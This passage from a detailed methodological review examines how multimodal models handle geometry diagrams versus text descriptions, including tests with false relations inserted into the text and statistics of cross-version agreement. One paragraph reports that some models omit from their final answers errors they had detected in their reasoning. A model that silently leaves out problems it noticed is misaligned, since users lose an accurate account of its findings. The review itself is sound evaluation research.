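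A perfect solver would score 100% on the first three measures and 0% on agreement. A solver that ignored the diagrams would give both problems in a pair the same answer, so it would score 100% on agreement and never get both right. Its paired accuracy could still reach 50%, because its answer can be right for one diagram in each pair.

The table gives results, in percent, for six of the nine models tested, all from 2024 or earlier. The expected figure is the paired accuracy squared, which is the share of pairs a model would solve completely if success on one diagram were independent of success on the other.

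| Model | Paired accuracy | Both correct, expected | Both correct, actual | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.8 | 21.0 | 19.1 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 48.3 | 23.3 | 20.3 | 51.5 |
| InternVL2-76B | 45.5 | 20.7 | 19.4 | 40.8 |
| MultiMath | 44.8 | 20.1 | 16.6 | 56.9 |
| InternVL2-8B | 38.3 | 14.7 | 16.6 | 34.0 |
| Math-LLaVA | 37.2 | 13.8 | 8.4 | 75.3 |

GPT-4o was no more likely to solve a problem when it had solved the same question with a slightly different diagram. It solved 393 of the 858 paired problems (45.8%). If its successes had been independent, it would have solved both problems in about 90 pairs, and it did so in 82 (19.1%). When it solved one problem of a pair, it therefore solved the other 41.7% of the time (19.1/45.8), which is no better than its overall accuracy on the paired problems. The shortfall of eight pairs could be chance, but one would expect a surplus,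 because some questions are easier than others and a model that can do the geometry and read the figure should succeed on both diagrams.

This does not mean that GPT-4o was guessing. The published percentages imply that it got both problems right in 82 of the 429 pairs, exactly one right in 229 and neither right in 118. Random guessing among four options would get both right in only about 27 pairs. GPT-4o repeated its answer in about 180 pairs, where it could get at most one problem right. It changed its answer in the other 249 and got both right in a third of them. It evidently read some of the diagrams, which raised the number of pairs with both right, and repeated its answer on many others, which lowered it. The two effects roughly cancel, so that number is close to what it would be if the two answers in each pair were independent.

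None of the nine models reached 50% paired accuracy, the most a solver could get without looking at the diagrams. Paired accuracy alone therefore cannot show that these models used the diagrams, but the share of complete pairs can. Agreement also has to be considered with the other measures, because random guessing among four options would lower it to 25%. InternVL2-8B had the lowest agreement, at 34.0%, but it solved fewer paired problems than GPT-4o.

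The annotators could also change the answer options when a new diagram alone did not change the answer, so the text is not always identical within a pair. If the measure of agreement compares option letters, the same letter may then stand for two different answers. Even so, scores on the benchmark reflected a known difference in training. MultiMath solved both problems in 16.6% of pairs after normal training, and in 10.3% when the mathematical problems in its training data had no diagrams.

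Liu and colleagues suspected that the image encoder misses small differences between diagrams, so they added one or two more encoders to G-LLaVA. This improved its answers to general questions about images, but its overall accuracy on HC-M3D fell from 45.4% to about 40%.

Some changes to a diagram should not change the answer. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes a benchmark, MathLens, in which researchers mirror, rotate or relabel geometry diagrams, or add random lines and shapes to them. Mirroring the circle drawing, for example, leaves angle ABC at 55 degrees. A model that always changed its answer would do well on HC-M3D's agreement measure but badly on these diagrams, and a model that never changed its answer would do the opposite.

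### One false relation in a description

In *ChitraMiti*, Reza, Maria and colleagues (2026) kept the diagrams the same and changed one spatial relation in the descriptions of 200 of the 1,000 test problems, so that each description contradicted its diagram. They swapped "perpendicular" and "parallel" in 100 problems, "above" and "below" in 40, "inside" and "outside" in 24, and other pairs of terms in 36. They gave the models the diagram, the false description and the question.

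The table compares accuracy on these problems with the paper's unaltered baseline, in percent. The last column is the standard error, in percentage points, expected if the 200 problems were a random sample of the 1,000 and the false relation had no effect.

| Model | Unaltered baseline | With a false relation | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B (2026) | 34.0 | 22.0 | −12.0 | 3.0 |
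| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 29.8 | 19.5 | −10.3 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 29.9 | 22.5 | −7.4 | 2.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B (2024) | 16.2 | 11.5 | −4.7 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 19.2 | 17.0 | −2.2 | 2.5 |

Reza and colleagues conclude that the models rarely check the text against the diagram. The numbers support this less well than they seem to.

The baseline comes from the full 1,000 problems instead of the 200 with a false relation. All five baseline figures equal the models' scores on the full set, and four of them are not multiples of 0.5%, as any accuracy on 200 problems must be. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the false relation with any difference between the 200 problems and the rest. For example, Gemma-4-26B solved 59.0% of the circle problems and about 26% of the others, so a subset with 10% circle problems instead of 23% would have lowered its score by more than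 four points even without any false text. Reza and colleagues call their subset stratified, which may rule out this particular shift, but problems whose descriptions contain a relation to exchange may be harder in other ways.

Chance could also explain the smallest drop, GPT-4o-mini's 2.2 points, which is less than one standard error. LLaMA-3.2-11B's drop is borderline at about two standard errors, and the other three are too large for chance alone to be a plausible explanation.

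The models also failed most problems before anyone altered the text. Gemma-4-26B failed 78% of the altered problems but also 66% of the unaltered ones, so the 78% doesn't support the paper's claim that the false text misled even the strongest model on most items. If Gemma would have solved 34% of this subset without the change, or 68 problems, the 44 it did solve are a net loss of 24, or about a third. The paper also doesn't support the abstract's claim that the false relation often misleads models on items they otherwise answer correctly, because it reports only totals and doesn't compare each item before and after the change.

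Even a real drop in accuracy does not show that a model followed the false text. Only the original answer counts as correct, so a reply that points out the contradiction is marked wrong, as is any ordinary mistake. A model can also follow the false text and still give the original answer. For example, moving C from above AB to below it leaves angle ABC at 55 degrees. Gemma-4-26B scored 32.5% when "above" and "below" were exchanged and 19.0% when "perpendicular" and "parallel" were, which would fit the idea that the first exchange more often leaves the answer unchanged. But LLaMA-3.2-11B scored lower on the first exchange (5.0%, or two of 40 problems) than on the second (14.0%), so the models show no common pattern.

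One published case shows a model following the text. The original description states that AB is perpendicular to BC, and the correct answer is 90 degrees. When "perpendicular" was changed to "parallel", Gemma-4-26B answered 0 degrees even though the diagram shows a right angle, which makes sense only if the answer came from the false description.

### False text that leads to a recognisable answer

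The right-angle case works because the false statement leads to a distinct answer. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to 1,000 MathVista problems. For each problem, GPT-4o wrote one description that leads to the correct answer and another that leads to a specific wrong one. The instructions warned the tested models that the text might contain errors.

The researchers then compared what each model answered from the image, from the text, and from both together. They kept only the problems on which the image and the text led the model to different answers, and calculated

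*Text preference ratio* = *T* / (*T* + *V*),

where *T* is the number of answers given to both sources together that match the model's answer from the text, and *V* is the number that match its answer from the image. Answers that match neither do not count. The table gives results for four of the ten models, in percent.

| Model | Image only | Image and false description | Text preference ratio |
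|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 56.3 | 49.3 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 41.2 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 55.4 | 28.9 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.3 | 23.9 | 80.3 |

Here, many of the answers that became wrong followed the text. GPT-4o mini, which lost only 2.2 points on ChitraMiti, lost 28.4 points here and followed the false description in four of five countable cases. Its small drop on ChitraMiti is therefore not evidence that it checks descriptions against diagrams.

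How often a model follows false text depends strongly on the task. GPT-4o did so in 18.0% of countable cases on scanned documents, 27.1% on photographs and 49.0% on MathVista. Mathematics may be a special case because the false description gives the model a ready route to an answer, while the image still requires work. A model that is unsure of its own solution therefore gains a lot by following the text. MathVista contains much besides geometry, so these percentages do not measure how models handle geometry diagrams in particular.

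In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) added two controls that the ChitraMiti test lacks. They tested ten open models that write out their reasoning, and placed one false statement at the start of it. One test set has 1,000 mathematics problems, each with its whole text printed in an image. They scored each model only on the items it had solved both without an added statement and with a true one. They sorted the answers into recovery (the correct answer), adoption (the answer that follows from the false statement) and everything else.

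On the mathematics problems, the models recovered on average 77.6% of the time and adopted the false statement 14.3% of the time. When a neutral sentence with no facts in it was placed at the same point, 93.6% of the answers stayed correct, so about six points of the loss can occur without any false information. On questions about photographs, the models recovered only 49.8% of the time. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a false number in an equation clashes with the printed evidence, whereas a wrong colour in a photograph is as plausible as the right one.

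Gemma-4-26B recovered on 99.7% of the mathematics items, while ERNIE-4.5-VL, an open model from Baidu, recovered on 50.7%. Yet Gemma-4-26B had the largest drop of all on ChitraMiti, where it had to answer without written reasoning. That restriction may explain part of the drop, but the false statements also differ in kind and position between the two tests. When Lyu and colleagues moved the same sentence from the model's reasoning to the user's message, some models recovered more often and others less, so the position of a false statement affects the results. The images in the mathematics items show problem statements rather than figures, so these items also test how well a model reads printed words and formulas.

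Extra text can make a model answer wrongly even when it contradicts nothing. In *Moground*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant captions to questions about photographs, charts, paintings and medical scans. Seven small open models got wrong between 3.4% and 13.6% of the questions they had answered correctly from the image alone. Captions made of shuffled words or filler of the same length caused fewer errors. An experiment with false text therefore also needs a version with extra text that contradicts nothing. Otherwise, errors caused by distraction may be counted as trust in the text.

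### Whether models report a contradiction

A model that notices a contradiction between the diagram and the text could point it out instead of silently relying on one of them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?*, using problems from MathVista and MATH-Vision. GPT-4o inserted seven kinds of error into the questions, 300 of each kind, and people checked the results. The researchers gave each faulty question to ten models twice, once on its own and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors.

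For the four kinds of error that the researchers classify as conflicts between text and image, the results were as follows, in percent.

| Model | Reported the error unprompted | Reported it when told to check | Followed the image | Followed the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 3.3 | 51.8 | 54.8 | 44.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 3.4 | 33.8 | 59.6 | 39.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 16.2 | 46.3 | 63.4 | 35.5 |
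| Aya Vision 8B (2025) | 3.5 | 34.1 | 26.7 | 69.6 |

The instruction made GPT-4o about 16 times as likely to report the error, so its failure to report errors in the first run was mostly not due to inability. However, the category of conflicts is loose, since it includes "The square has a radius of 10 cm", which is wrong whatever the image shows. The experiment also included no questions without errors, so a model that reported an error every time would have scored 100%.

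Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *MMPCBench* and did include sound questions, 639 in all, which they gave to seven models. The benchmark has 3,146 faulty questions from nine subjects, about a fifth of them mathematics. Of the 3,146, 284 contain a contradiction between text and image. A model is counted as reporting a fault only if its final answer explicitly points out that something is wrong with the input. The table shows the percentage of contradictions between text and image that models reported and the percentage of sound questions they flagged as faulty.

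| Model | Reported the contradiction | Complained about a sound question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.9 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (with written reasoning) | 21.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.2 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.5 | 0.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro's result is the strongest because it rarely flagged sound questions as faulty. Qwen3-VL-235B reported nearly as many contradictions but also wrongly flagged almost one in five sound questions. GPT-5.2's low figure may partly reflect a habit of leaving detected errors out of its answers. Li and colleagues could compare reasoning with final answers for five models, none of them from OpenAI. Across all kinds of faulty question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out of its answers 28% of the errors it had identified in its reasoning, and Gemini 3 Pro left out 34%. A model can therefore detect more errors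 than it reports. Gemini 3 Pro's 70.1% is far above the 16.2% that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached in the study by Yang and colleagues, but the two studies used different questions, so the difference does not measure how much the newer model improved.

Reza and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures only indirectly, through lost accuracy, whether a model checks the text against the diagram. For future work they propose a forced-choice task in which a model must state whether the two agree, for example by answering "Mismatch". In the circle problem, a model would see the drawing with the label 35° and a description that gives either 35 or 50 degrees, and would answer "Match" or "Mismatch". The score would no longer depend on whether the model can do the geometry, or on whether the altered fact affects the problem's answer.

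A test that asks whether a diagram and a description match needs as many matching descriptions as false ones. *CLASH* (2025), a multiple-choice benchmark of contradictions between images and text outside mathematics, shows why. InternVL-1.5 recognised only 16% of the conflicts but answered 93% of the items without a conflict correctly. InstructBLIP recognised 64% of the conflicts but got only 43% of the other items right, so it would look far better if the benchmark contained only conflicts. A simple remedy is to subtract the rate of false "Mismatch" answers from the rate of correct ones, which gives a score of zero to a model that always gives the same answer.

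The wording also reveals to the model that a mismatch is possible. A forced-choice test would therefore measure whether a model can find a contradiction when it looks for one. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that models do this far more often than they find one unprompted.

### What a solver should do when text and diagram disagree

All these tests assume that there is a right response, but in geometry the right response depends on which feature the diagram and text disagree about. Textbook diagrams are often not to scale. Under a common convention, used in the GRE, an American graduate admission test, test takers should not judge lengths or angles by their appearance, but they may assume that lines that look straight are straight and that points lie in the order shown.

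Under this convention, a drawing in which angle CAB looks like 50° but is labeled 35° contains no contradiction, and a solver should use 35°. The same is true when the text gives the 35° and the drawing has no label. A solver that measured the angle would be relying more on the diagram but would get the wrong answer.

The diagram takes precedence where the text leaves the arrangement open. In the MathVerse problem about angle BOC, only the figure shows whether the answer is 115 or 65 degrees. *Pi-GPS* (2025) describes a solver in which a vision-language model uses the diagram to resolve ambiguities in the problem text before the solving begins. HC-M3D's example of a point that moves along a circle is a fair test because it changes the arrangement without contradicting the text.

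Conventions about scale cannot resolve a conflict in which the text gives an angle as 35° and the diagram labels it 50°, or the text calls AB a diameter and the diagram marks the centre well away from AB. The solver should report the conflict and, if possible, give the answer for each reading.

ChitraMiti's false relations are harder to interpret. Its text describes the diagram, so a solver should trust the diagram when the two differ. But the models are only prompted to use the diagram and description together. In an ordinary exam problem, a statement that two lines are perpendicular is a given, and a solver should accept it even if the lines look slightly off. A model that has learned from exam problems therefore has some reason to follow the text when the difference is a few degrees, but not when the text calls two lines parallel and the diagram clearly shows a right angle.

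Relying too heavily on the diagram can also cause errors. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) examines models that draw their own figures to help solve a problem. Some of these figures violate the angle, parallel or tangent conditions that the problem requires, and a solver that trusts such a figure can pick the wrong similar triangles. The paper recommends checking these conditions before using a figure, and relying on the text when the figure is doubtful.

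Most of the accuracy scores in these experiments don't account for the best reply to a real contradiction. In the circle problem with 35° in the text and 50° in the drawing, a model would ideally point out the conflict and give both answers, 55° based on the text and 40° based on the drawing. A program that looks for a single reference answer may well mark this reply wrong.

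## Comparing the same problem across versions, one problem at a time

Most of the studies so far compare average accuracies. Two averages can be equal even when a model solves one set of problems from the description and a different set from the diagram. Comparing the answers problem by problem shows whether the model fails the same problems in both versions. If it does, the geometry itself is probably too hard for it; otherwise, which problems it solves depends on how it receives the facts.

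### Equal averages, different problems

Suppose two models each attempt 100 problems twice, once from the description only and once from the diagram only. Each model gets 60 right both times, so each has a modality gap of zero.

| | P: right from diagram | P: wrong from diagram | Q: right from diagram | Q: wrong from diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from description | 55 | 5 | 36 | 24 |
| Wrong from description | 5 | 35 | 24 | 16 |

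Model P fails on nearly the same problems in both versions. Model Q solves 48 of the 100 problems in one version but not the other. It solves 84 in at least one version, compared with 65 for Model P.

*Cross-version agreement* is the share of problems on which a model is right both times or wrong both times. It is 90% for Model P and 52% for Model Q. Some agreement arises by chance, and if *p* and *q* are the two accuracies, its expected size is

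*Chance agreement* = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*).

For both models, the agreement expected by chance is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Model Q's results in the two versions therefore match no more often than if they were independent. Chance agreement rises quickly with accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that it reaches 90.5% when accuracy is 95% in both versions.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared the errors of people and image-recognition networks and corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa:

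*Kappa* = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0.79 for Model P and 0 for Model Q. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two solvers use the same strategy.

Average accuracies only set limits on the share of problems a model solves in both versions. According to *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), that share is at most the lower accuracy and at least the sum of the two accuracies minus 1 (or zero, if that is negative). With 60% accuracy on each version, it can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Kappa also has a ceiling when the accuracies differ, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out. With accuracies of 30% and 10%, the model must solve at least 20% of the problems in only one version, so agreement cannot exceed 80%. Chance agreement is 66%, so kappa cannot exceed 0.41.

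Agreement also counts shared failures, which make up most of the data when a model is weak. One measure in *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) leaves them out. It is the share of problems solved in at least one version that are not solved in every version. This share is 15% (10/65) for Model P and 57% (48/84) for Model Q.

None of these measures separates the effect of changing the version from ordinary randomness. A model that samples its answers may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next with the same input, so a careful comparison needs repeated attempts at each version.

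### Text problems with diagrams written as code

Ye, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, compared versions problem by problem to find training material. They built their dataset, ODA-Data, from 97,000 geometry problems stated entirely in text. They removed the easy ones, which left 16,000, and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write a diagram for each in TikZ, a language for drawing with code. They kept a diagram only if the code ran, the drawing matched the text, and the drawing did not give away the answer. Gemini 3 Pro also made the last two checks.

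Gemini 3 Pro then deleted from the text only the properties explicitly marked in the diagram. The word "isosceles" stayed unless the equal sides had tick marks, and a right angle stayed unless it had a corner mark. A model solving the problem therefore did not have to judge a relation by eye, whereas it does in MathVerse's vision-intensive version.

Each problem has three versions: the full text, the diagram with the shortened text, and the full text with the diagram. These roughly match the description-only, diagram-only and combined conditions. Ye and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model from 2025, on the training part of ODA-Data. It solved 29.58% of the problems from the text, 10.54% from the diagram version and 26.84% from both, so the modality gap is 19.0 points and the diagram gain is −2.7 points.

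On some problems the model did better with the diagram version, which the averages don't show. One of these problems gives four points, A (−3, 0), B (1, −1), C (0, 3) and D (−1, 3), and asks for the smallest possible sum of the distances from a moving point P to all four. The sum is smallest where segments AC and BD cross, because there PA + PC equals the length of AC and PB + PD equals the length of BD. The answer is therefore 3√2 + 2√5, or about 8.71. Given the text, the model tried one position after another and settled on 8.74, but it found the exact answer from the diagram version. Ye and colleagues say the drawing makes the crossing obvious, but the excerpt they print leaves out the steps in which the model would have used it.

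One problem has a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15 and three semicircles, each with its diameter on one side and touching the other two sides. Each diameter is shorter than the side it lies on. On the side of length 13, for example, it is about 11.6. The model worked this out from the text version, but from the diagram version it took each diameter to be a whole side. Both versions describe the diameters in the same sentence, and they differ only in that the diagram version gives the three side lengths in the drawing instead of the text.

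Another published example casts doubt on whether the versions always contain the same facts. Square A has a side of 20 metres and the same area as squares B and C together, and the question asks for the combined perimeter of B and C. The text adds only that A and B share a side, as do B and C. Taken literally, this is impossible, because B would be as large as A. Without the shared-side condition, any two squares whose areas add up to 400 fit, and their combined perimeter can be anything from just over 80 to about 113 metres. The reference answer, 112, requires sides of 12 and 16. Ye and colleagues attribute the model's failure on the text version to misunderstanding "share a common side", but the text does not determine the answer.

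### Which version was best

Ye and colleagues report that the text version was best for 51.14% of the problems, the diagram version for 37.98% and the combination for 10.88%. The last two shares do not fit their other results. In a separate comparison of the text and diagram versions, the diagram version did better on 15.7% of the problems and equally well on 13.8%, so it could be the best of all three on at most 29.5%. When the training method later had to choose the best version for each problem, it also chose the combination far more often than the diagram version. Both conflicts disappear if the paper has swapped the two shares, and the diagram version was best for about 11% and the combination for about 38%.

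Either way, the text was not the best version for almost half of the problems. Before training, the model's average success rate was 36.0% on each problem's best version and 29.6% on the text. Part of this gap comes from noise, because the highest of three noisy estimates tends to be too high.

### How the selection creates the asymmetry

ODA-Data cannot show how common such differences are, because Ye and colleagues chose problems that have them. Qwen3-VL-4B attempted each problem's text and diagram versions 32 times. A version counted as failing if at most one attempt was correct, and Ye and colleagues kept a problem only if exactly one of its versions failed. This left about 2,000 problems. A similar filter would keep only Model P's ten discordant items, and the model's agreement would fall from 90% to zero.

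Some problems pass this filter by luck. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time from either version. The chance of at most one success in 32 attempts at a given version is 0.95³² + 32 × 0.05 × 0.95³¹, or about 52%. The chance that this happens for exactly one version is 2 × 0.52 × 0.48, or about 50%, so about half of such problems would enter the set as examples of asymmetry.

The 13.8% of ties in the separate comparison suggest that this happened. The selection rule requires one version to have at most one success and the other at least two, which excludes ties. The ties must therefore come from new attempts, in which the difference between the versions had vanished.

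Ye and colleagues also tested the model on 309 problems from the same source without this filter. It solved 35.89% from the text and 35.40% from the diagram version, a gap of half a point instead of 19. The paper doesn't report how many of these problems the model solved in both versions, so it may have solved different problems in each.

The preferred version seems to depend partly on the problem. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B favoured the same version as the 4B model on 89.6% of the problems where both had a preference. The two models are closely related, so models from other companies might agree less.

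### Using the better version to train the worse one

MIRROR is a training method that uses these differences. It builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts each problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. MIRROR adds a comparison between versions:

1. The model attempts each problem 16 times from the text, from the diagram version and from both together.
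2. The version with the highest success rate becomes the teacher for that problem.
3. The model writes a solution from the text or the diagram version. A slowly updated copy of the same model receives the teacher version and rates how likely it finds each token of that solution.
4. Training rewards correct answers and also moves the model towards the tokens that the copy finds likely.

Before training, the model could solve 42.5% of the training problems in both the text version and the diagram version. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 53.6% and MIRROR to 60.7%. Ye and colleagues count a problem as solvable if at least one attempt succeeds, which is a low bar. The model had trained on these problems, so some of the increase may come from remembering answers.

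The results on problems kept out of training are better evidence. The table gives the average percentage chance that a single attempt is correct.

| Test problems | Version | Before training | GRPO on both versions | MIRROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for asymmetry | Text | 32.91 | 39.18 | 45.67 |
| Selected for asymmetry | Diagram | 12.30 | 17.99 | 23.57 |
| Unfiltered | Text | 35.89 | 39.15 | 41.29 |
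| Unfiltered | Diagram | 35.40 | 36.87 | 39.40 |

MIRROR improved the model's results on both versions but did not close the gap between them. On the selected problems, the gap was 20.6 points before training and 22.1 after. The share of problems solved in both versions rose because the model got better at each, with the larger relative gain on diagrams, where it started low.

MIRROR and GRPO trained on the same problems in the same versions, and MIRROR did better on all four rows. Exposure to both versions therefore taught the model less than being told which one worked. MIRROR used about 37.5% more computation per step, but its training reward was still higher when Ye and colleagues compared the two at roughly equal computation. Some earlier failures on diagrams did not come from missing facts, because the model improved after training on the same inputs. In a check of its mistakes, reasoning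 errors became rarer while perception errors hardly changed, so the gains do not show that the model reads diagrams better.

To show that the asymmetry itself causes the gain, Ye and colleagues also trained a control model on paired problems without a clear difference between versions. They report that MIRROR beat it by 22.15 points on diagrams. Since MIRROR scored 23.57%, the control must have scored about 1.4%, far below the untrained model's 12.30%. Either the control training damaged the model or the reported gap is wrong, so the experiment is weak evidence that the asymmetry causes the gain.

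### Agreement outside geometry

Geometry diagrams and texts rarely contain exactly the same facts. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by using four fields that have standard notations for both images and text. It shows a chess position as a picture of the board or a line of letters and numbers, a molecule as a structural diagram or a string of symbols, music as a printed staff or a text code, and a network as a drawing of nodes and links or a table of zeros and ones. The match is close but not perfect, since the chess code also records whether a player may still castle. The benchmark has 3,200 multiple-choice questions with four options each.

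Tang and colleagues tested 21 models and measured how often each gave the same final answer from the text notation as from the image, counting two different wrong answers as disagreement. If a model's accuracies on the two versions are *p* and *q*, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, chance agreement is *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)/3. The last column gives this value for each model. All figures are percentages.

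| Model | Text notation | Image | Both | Same answer from text and image | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 80.4 | 63.2 | 85.7 | 62.7 | 53.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 82.7 | 57.8 | 81.4 | 57.5 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 63.5 | 48.2 | 62.7 | 50.3 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) | 54.7 | 47.5 | 51.9 | 44.7 | 33.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B (2024) | 28.9 | 33.0 | 32.3 | 28.7 | 25.4 |

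Tang and colleagues conclude that most models give the same answer to both inputs little more often than chance would predict. Their baseline assumes the same accuracy for both inputs, which makes the models look less consistent than they are. For GPT-5, using its average accuracy of 76.5% over all three conditions gives a chance level of 60.4%, only 2.3 points below the observed agreement. Using the two separate accuracies widens the margin to 9.5 points. Because those accuracies differ by 17.2 points, GPT-5's agreement could be at most 82.8%, and the observed agreement is about a third of the way from chance to that maximum. The true chance level may be somewhat higher than in the table, because models choose some wrong options more often than others.

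Agreement between versions would probably be higher if the image only showed the same words as the text. Van Sprang and colleagues gave 15 models questions as text, as a picture of the text and as a mixture of the two, and scored only questions whose printed text the model could copy correctly. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer in all three forms 90.7% of the time, compared with 58.4% in *SEAM*, where it also answered each question in three forms. Part of this difference is because van Sprang's questions were easier. Weaker models were far less consistent. For example, Phi-4, an open Microsoft model, solved 85.9% of a set of arithmetic word problems in at least one form but only 36.7% in all three.

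The averages in *SEAM* also combine opposite results from different fields. GPT-5 solved 80.6% of the music questions from the text code and 34.3% from the printed staff, but did slightly better from the picture in chess. On networks, where the table and the drawing contain the same facts, it solved 79.1% of the questions from the table, 68.4% from the drawing, and 99.9% with both. If its errors on the two sources were independent, it would have solved about 93% of the questions from at least one of them, so either the errors must have overlapped very little or it used the sources to check each other. Adding the drawing to the table lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score on the same questions from 97.4% to 93.6%.

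### Two different solvers

Comparing a text solver with an image solver gives weaker evidence when they are different models. In *GeometryZero*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter models to add auxiliary lines to a figure when these help. One received the diagrams as code or formal statements, and the other received images, including figures redrawn with the lines it had added. The text model averaged 57.47% over four benchmarks, and the vision-language model averaged 52.84%. Wang and colleagues suggest that formal language is more precise and easier to reason with.

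Before this training, the text model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 48.30%, and the vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 42.71%. After training, the gap fell from 5.6 points to 4.6. The remaining gap may come from the different input, from differences between the two starting models, or from both. Giving the vision-language model the same code without images would have separated these explanations. For the MathVista and OlympiadBench problems, GPT-4o wrote the code and people checked it against the diagrams, so the text solver did not have to read a diagram.

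Wang and colleagues do not compare the solvers problem by problem either. The two solvers scored 78.81% and 74.68% on Geometry3K, a set of school geometry problems, so the share of problems that both solved could be anywhere from about 53% to 75%.

### Splitting ability into image, text and cross-modal parts

A statistical model can combine the answers of many systems to estimate what each gains from the image, from the text and from having both. Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, adapted a method from educational testing. Ordinary item response theory gives each test taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and predicts

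*Chance of a right answer* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a* × (ability − difficulty))),

where *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong from weak test takers. If *a* is 1 and the ability exceeds the difficulty by 1, the chance is 73%.

Uebayashi and colleagues split the ability into four parts:

*Ability* = base + image part (if there is an image) + text part (if there is text) + cross-modal part (if there are both)

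They split the difficulty and *a* the same way. The cross-modal part is the ability with both sources minus the base and the two single-source parts. Estimating the four parts requires four input formats, including one with neither image nor text, in which a model receives only instructions and answer options. The image-only format omits the question along with the rest of the text, so it differs from the diagram-only condition used in geometry studies.

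The method needs answers from many models to many questions so that it can tell an easy question from a strong model. Uebayashi and colleagues used 24 models on about 1,000 questions from each of three multiple-choice benchmarks. Not every model has to answer every question. On MMMU, answers from a random 10% of model-question pairs were enough to choose a small set of questions that gave nearly the same model ranking as the full benchmark.

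The estimates for individual models are less stable. The table shows two of them.

| Model | Benchmark | Image part | Text part | Cross-modal part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MMMU | 1.4 | 0.68 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MathVista | 0.93 | 0.99 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | SEED-Bench | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | MMMU | 0.78 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | MathVista | 0.63 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
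| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SEED-Bench | 0.35 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Uebayashi and colleagues infer from the MMMU results that Claude 3.7 Sonnet relies heavily on text and integrates images poorly. On SEED-Bench, a set of general questions about images, the same model has a text part of zero and a high cross-modal part. The benchmarks differ, but such inferences are also mathematically unsafe, because adding the same amount to every model's image part and making the image correspondingly less helpful on every question leaves all the predictions unchanged. The estimates can therefore be used to rank models on one part, but not to show that a model's text part is larger than its cross-modal part. Only the researchers' limits, from zero to a fixed maximum, fix the values, and several values lie exactly at those limits. Because no part can be negative, the method also cannot directly represent a model whose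 cross-modal ability is worse than none, as when a diagram makes its answers worse.

Human answers gave little support to the estimated difficulties. Nine crowd workers answered 200 questions from each benchmark with the image, the text or both. Their gain from having both, relative to the average for the image alone and the text alone, correlated with the questions' cross-modal difficulty at 0.35 on SEED-Bench, 0.08 on MMMU and −0.16 on MathVista. The workers got only 23% of the MathVista questions right even with both, so their answers are a poor standard for that benchmark.

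## Failing to read the picture or failing to reason from it

When a model solves a problem from its description but not from its diagram, it may have misread the diagram, or read it correctly and reasoned worse. Benchmarks count the answer as wrong in both cases. In the circle problem, a model that makes the reading error of attaching the 35° label to corner B answers 35 degrees. A model that reads the label correctly but forgets the right angle at C makes a reasoning error, and might subtract 35 from 180 and answer 145 degrees.

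Researchers disagree about which error matters more. Kang and colleagues argue that models fail at geometry mainly because they misread diagrams. Lau and colleagues argue that models often read an image correctly but still reason from it less well than from text. Part of the disagreement arises because Kang and colleagues studied diagrams, whereas Lau and colleagues relied mainly on pictures of printed text.

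### Replacing the diagram with a transcription

One way to separate the two errors is to write out the contents of a diagram and give the solver this text in place of the picture. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Text Replace Vision?*, did this with flowcharts. They put the same questions to the same model with one of three inputs:

- the image
- a transcription of the image, which a model wrote without knowing the question
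- the true structure, taken from the file that produced the image

They define two gaps:

*Acquisition gap* = accuracy from the transcription − accuracy from the true structure

*Sufficiency gap* = accuracy from the true structure − accuracy from the image

The acquisition gap is negative when the transcription has lost or distorted something the solver needs. The sufficiency gap is positive when the solver does better with the true facts in text than with the image, so it is a modality gap measured with a description known to be correct. The two gaps add up to the difference between the solver's performance with the transcription and with the image.

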